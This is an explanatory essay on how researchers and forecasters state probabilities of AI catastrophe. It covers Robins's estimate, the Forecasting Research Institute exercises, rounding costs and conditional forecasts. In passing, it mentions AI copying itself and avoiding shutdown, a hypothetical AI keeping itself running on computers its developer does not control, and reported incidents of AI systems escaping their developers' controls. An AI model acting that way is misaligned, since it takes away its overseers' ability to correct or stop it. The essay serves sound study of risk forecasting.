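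Robins, who writes about AI risk on his own blog, went to two decimal places and still moved sixfold in a year. He explains why in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (Robins, 2026). He reaches his independent impression by multiplying his credences in a series of claims that would each prevent doom, such as that AI won't try to conquer the universe. That figure rose only from 37.5 to 42.22 percent, a factor of 1.2. Most of the change came from deciding that he had given too much weight to reasons for discounting it, including the opinions of superforecasters and the apparent calm of AI developers. He now gives superforecasters 60 percent of the weight and himself 40:

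0.6 × 0.88 + 0.4 × 42.22 = 17.42 percent

The 0.88 percent is their median for AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2050. With the 80 percent weight Robins says he gave them the year before, the same inputs would produce about 9 percent. He admits that 60 is largely arbitrary. So he was fairly firm in his reading of the arguments but not in his published number, and readers couldn't judge how firm he was in either from the two decimals.

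### Why the cases don't settle it

In the table, narrow figures changed more than wide ones, which is the opposite of what the legislator assumed. But Kokotajlo's single figure hardly changed at all, and six people with a known change are too few to support a conclusion either way. Most of them are famous, and some kinds of speaker are probably more likely to become famous than others. People are also more likely to mention large changes. Hendrycks had a reason to bring up his old figure because it was so different, while somebody who had stayed at 20 percent would be less likely to remark on it.

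The people in the table also had different amounts of news to respond to. Hendrycks's estimates span two years that included the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, while Musk's two statements were 11 months apart. Someone with a firmly held view can change their estimate more than someone with a weakly held one if more happens between their statements.

Some of the movement may come from a change in the event being estimated rather than a change of mind. Amodei's description of the event had become vaguer by 2025, and Hendrycks specified neither an event nor a date for either figure. If Hendrycks meant extinction the first time and any permanent loss of control the second, part of the jump would come from the broader definition.

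Amodei never said that his 2023 estimate was 17.5 percent. That figure is the midpoint of his range, chosen for convenience, and the 1.6-fold increase in his odds depends on it. If he privately believed 10 percent in 2023, his odds have tripled, and if he believed 25 percent, they haven't changed.

If a speaker gave a very wide range, hardly any later statement could show that their view had changed. Leike could have gone from 15 percent to 85 without leaving his range, though that would multiply the odds by 32, twice Hendrycks's minimum. If he gave 85 percent tomorrow, nobody could tell whether he had changed his mind or had believed it since 2023.

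### How sure the speakers said they were

The speakers' remarks only partly support the assumption that a wider range meant a less firmly held view. Legg said "I don't know" before giving his range of 5 to 50 percent, and Emmett Shear said his range was wide because he was uncertain. Kokotajlo, who gave a single figure of 70 percent, thought people whose estimates were below about 20 percent were "being very unreasonable", which suggests he held his view firmly.

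A wider range did not always mean a less firmly held view. Hinton called his narrow range a wild guess, and Christiano warned that his separate point estimates might change from day to day. Robins wrote that he was "not especially confident" in his figure of 17.42 percent and had "wide error bars in both directions". Karnofsky gave one of the widest ranges but had a firm opinion about people whose estimates fell outside it.

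Almost everyone who gives a probability of AI catastrophe also says that the number is rough. They may say so out of courtesy, or because a good argument would change their estimate. Finding out which requires presenting them with the arguments and seeing whether they change their estimates.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice tested whether discussion changes people's forecasts. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a 2022 tournament in which specialists and superforecasters discussed threats to humanity for four months. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments, but neither group changed the other's views much. The median AI expert ended at a 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 percent.

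Critics suspected that the participants hadn't engaged properly with each other's arguments, so the institute ran a smaller, more intensive exercise in April and May 2023. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe recruiting 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, and 11 "concerned" participants, mostly AI safety researchers. Over eight weeks the skeptics spent a median of 80 hours on the exercise and the concerned group 31. They read, argued on a forum and held video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's view. They debated whether by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, strictly defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

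| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The odds implied by the concerned group's median forecast fell by a factor of 1.3, and those implied by the sceptics' median rose by a factor of 1.2. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six attributed the change to how governments and the public had responded to AI that spring. One of them went from 60 to 30 percent. Only one of the six cited something like an argument from the sceptics, a better understanding of how often other species had survived the arrival of humans.

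Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the lack of movement, since each group could list the other's best arguments much as that group did. Bravado doesn't explain it either, since many participants kept their numbers while stressing how unreliable such long-range forecasts are. One called her own a "very rough back-of-the-envelope estimate".

All 22 participants gave single figures, so the exercise provides no comparison between wide and narrow ranges. It does show that people can call an estimate rough and still hold it firmly against argument. But the organisers had picked participants who disagreed strongly, and people nearer the middle might have been easier to persuade.

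Some of the disagreement came from the deadline. The concerned group gave a median of 40 percent, and the sceptics 30 percent, for a broader set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. A sceptic could therefore give 0.12 percent for this century and a fairly high estimate for later centuries.

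Superforecasters also seem to have held their views firmly as events unfolded. Robins reports that in the institute's survey of May and June 2026, their median chance of AI killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 was 2.4 percent. In the 2022 tournament, their median for an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 2.13 percent. Between the two surveys, in July 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an outcome superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance. The panels may have had different members, so this is only suggestive. But if the panels are comparable, a large mistake about AI's abilities barely changed the group's estimate of the danger.

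Scientists who run joint studies with their opponents report more changes of mind. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a 2025 study of such scientists, found that about 34 percent said they or their opponent had shifted their beliefs, 24 percent said nobody had, and 41 percent said it was complicated. These are self-reports, and nobody measured how much beliefs had changed. The scientists could also test their disagreements by experiment, which the two groups arguing about 2100 could not do.

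### Asking people what would move them

Rosenberg and colleagues also measured firmness directly. They asked participants to name events that could happen by 2030, then estimate how likely each one was and how likely catastrophe would be if it happened. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Participants expected the answer to reduce the gap between a typical pair's estimates of catastrophe from 22.7 points to about 21.5.

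The report illustrates a useful question with a concerned person who puts the risk at 25 percent and sees a one in five chance of some reassuring event. If it happens, her estimate would drop to 6.2 percent, and if it doesn't, it would rise to 29.7. Weighted by their chances, these average to her present 25, as they must. She could honestly report "6 to 30 percent", a range with a width of 6.7 (the ratio of the odds at its two ends), and say what each end stood for.

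A low estimate limits how much a person can expect it to rise. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1 percent can't consistently think there is more than a 10 percent chance that she will later put it above 1 percent, because that possibility alone would bring the average of her possible future estimates above 0.1 percent. So a sceptic who expects her estimate to stay low isn't necessarily being stubborn.

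For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether people they trusted would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because a respected colleague's change of view would suggest surprising news. It also means that how firmly a person holds her view depends partly on how firmly the people she trusts hold theirs.

### What rounding costs

The width of a range may be a poor guide to how firmly the speaker held the view, and in some cases it does harm, because a listener who has to act on the range must turn it into a single number and may lose something the speaker knew.

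*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) measured this loss for political forecasts, using 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The 380 questions included whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. Each forecast received a Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so lower is better. A forecast of 60 percent scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't.

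They then divided the scale from 0 to 100 percent into a few equal bins, replaced each forecast with the middle of its bin and calculated the scores again. With three bins, for example, every forecast above 67 percent became 83.3. The table shows how much worse the average scores became.

| Forecasters | Seven bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
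| Trained, working in groups | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' percentages look very large partly because their scores were low to begin with. The medians are smaller, at 142 percent for two bins, but they also show the best forecasters losing the most.

A listener who turns "10 to 20 percent" into 15 is also rounding. Hinton's range spans 10 points, less than one of the seven bins, so rounding it should lose little accuracy. Leike's spans 80, more than one of the two bins. Suppose a forecaster knows that events of a certain kind happen 15 percent of the time. If she says 15, her average Brier score is 0.1275 (lower is better). If she says "10 to 25" and her listener uses the midpoint, 17.5, the score is 0.1281. If she says "10 to 90" and her listener uses 50, it is 0.25, almost twice as bad.

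This matters only if the speaker has the finer knowledge. For forecasts below about 14 percent, where many researchers put AI catastrophe, rounding into seven bins improved the median result by half a percent for forecasters as a whole but made it 32 percent worse for superforecasters. Small differences between low probabilities were therefore informative when the best forecasters stated them, and much less so otherwise. Nobody has a track record on extinction that would show which group Hinton or Amodei belongs to. The tournament's forecasts were also made an average of 76 days before the question closed, and Friedman and colleagues say they can't draw conclusions from their data about horizons of several years.

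About half of the forecasts were multiples of 10, and another quarter were other multiples of five. The ends of the ranges given by Hinton, Amodei and Leike are also all multiples of five.

### One figure, and what would change it

American intelligence agencies use separate terms for how likely a claim is and how good the basis for it is, but Friedman and colleagues note that analysts often conflate the two. In a public assessment of Russian interference in the 2016 US election, the CIA and FBI expressed "high confidence" that Vladimir Putin wanted to help Donald Trump, while the National Security Agency (NSA) expressed "moderate confidence". Readers couldn't tell whether the NSA thought the claim less likely or had thinner evidence for it. A probability range for AI catastrophe is ambiguous in the same way.

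In 2016, Karnofsky came close to separating the width of a range from how firmly the view was held. He gave the chance of transformative AI within 20 years as "at least 10% with moderate robustness, and at least 1% with high robustness". This implies he would be surprised if his estimate fell below 10 percent and astonished if it fell below 1. He doesn't say what could lower it that far, or how high it might go.

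Scott Alexander, a blogger who writes often about AI, is more explicit in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (2026). He defines a point of no return after which humans could not stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He puts the chance that the first AIs to pass it will want to eliminate humanity at 20 percent with the safety work companies do now, and 50 percent with only normal corporate incentives. After each figure he lists arguments for going higher and lower. He uses ranges only for dates, giving a 25 percent chance by 2027 and a 75 percent chance by 2045 that AI will be able to do 90 percent of knowledge work. The meaning of this range is clear because half of his credence lies between the two dates.

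The method that Rosenberg and colleagues used would add a test that somebody can check. Suppose a speaker is inclined to say "my p(doom) is 10 to 30 percent". With invented figures, she could say this instead:

> I think there is a 15 percent chance that AI kills most people by 2050, allowing for the precautions I expect companies and governments to take. If testers find by 2030 that an AI system has kept itself running for a month on computers its developer doesn't control, I'll go up to 30 percent. If they look and find nothing like that, I'll go down to 10 percent. I think there is a one in four chance that they find such a system.

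The 10 and the 30 are still there, but each is now tied to a particular outcome. A listener can check that they fit the 15, since a quarter of 30 plus three quarters of 10 is 15. In 2030 anyone can see whether she changed her estimate as she said she would. A speaker who can't think of any finding that would change her estimate could say so, and her audience would learn that her view is firm.

A forecaster needs to say which way evidence would move her estimate, because people read the same events differently. After a run of incidents in which AI systems escaped their developers' controls, Robins became more hopeful that humans would catch a misaligned AI in time, because companies and officials had reacted. Sceptics in the 2023 exercise, by contrast, expected that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would worry them more.

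The statement is too long for most headlines, but a journalist with room for one sentence could print the first, which would be accurate on its own.
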